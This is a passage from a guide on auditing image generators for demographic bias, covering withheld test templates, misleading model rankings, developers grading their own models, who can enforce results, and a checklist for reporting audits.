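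A reasonable compromise is to publish most of the templates and withhold a few similar ones. If a later version of the model improves only on the published templates, the developer has probably tuned it to those templates. The auditor should not republish reference photographs unless the people in them agreed. Printing hundreds of demeaning pictures would repeat the harm, so it is better to show a few and give researchers the rest on request.

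Rankings of models can easily mislead. When Mucher and colleagues compared the racial mix of the images with census figures, Flux Schnell came first and Stable Diffusion 3.5 last. But Flux scored 0.310 and Imagen 0.312, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, and Imagen did better on occupations. Stable Diffusion, though last, had the most varied skin tones. An average can also hide a poor result for the group that matters most. Suppose one model scores 10, 10 and 4 for three groups and another scores 7 for each, where higher is better. The first has the higher average, 8 against 7, but the second is much better for anyone who wants pictures of the third group.

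Developers may quote a good score as proof that a model is fair. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit like theirs can justify stopping a product but can't by itself justify releasing one, and they call their benchmark "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". The risk is greater when developers test their own models. Hickok (2026) criticizes the OMB memo for allowing this in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. A vendor could try several encoders and submit the most flattering result. A buyer can prevent this by specifying the groups, encoder and score in advance, or by having someone else run the test. A specific finding, such as "We found no gap above 10% between these four groups in these eight scenes", is also harder to misuse than "the model is unbiased".

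Few people can force a developer to act on the results. Discrimination law mostly covers decisions about things like jobs, housing and services, so someone who feels demeaned by a set of portraits will usually have no claim. Buyers have more power. The federal clause lets the government suspend a language model at any time, and a school district could negotiate a similar term for an image generator. People in the reference photographs have some power over the auditor, since those who consented under the GDPR can withdraw their consent. Everyone else has to rely mainly on publicity, which seems to have worked on the companies named in *Gender Shades*.

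### A reporting checklist

A published audit should include:

- who paid for it, who carried it out, their employers, and any control the funder had over publication
- the groups, why the auditor chose them, who from those groups took part, and where they disagreed
- how images got into each group, with the instructions to raters or classifiers and their rate of agreement
- the exact model version, dates, settings and prompts, including any prompts that the service rewrote
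- the number of attempts, refusals, rejected images and scored images for each group
- the encoder, the similarity function and the main score, and which of these the auditor chose in advance
- each group's own score, the diversity gap as a ratio, its interval, and the smallest gap worth reporting
- results with other encoders, with other scores and with the rejected images put back
- the source of the reference photographs, the consent behind them, and the scores they received
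- the raters' pay, protections and backgrounds, with each group's judgements shown separately
- a sample of images from every group, chosen at random
- the legal basis for any sensitive data, who had access, and when the auditor will delete them
- the standard of fairness behind any claim that a gap is unfair
- what the auditor has held back and why, the developer's reply, and an address for corrections
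- the groups, uses and model versions that the result does not cover
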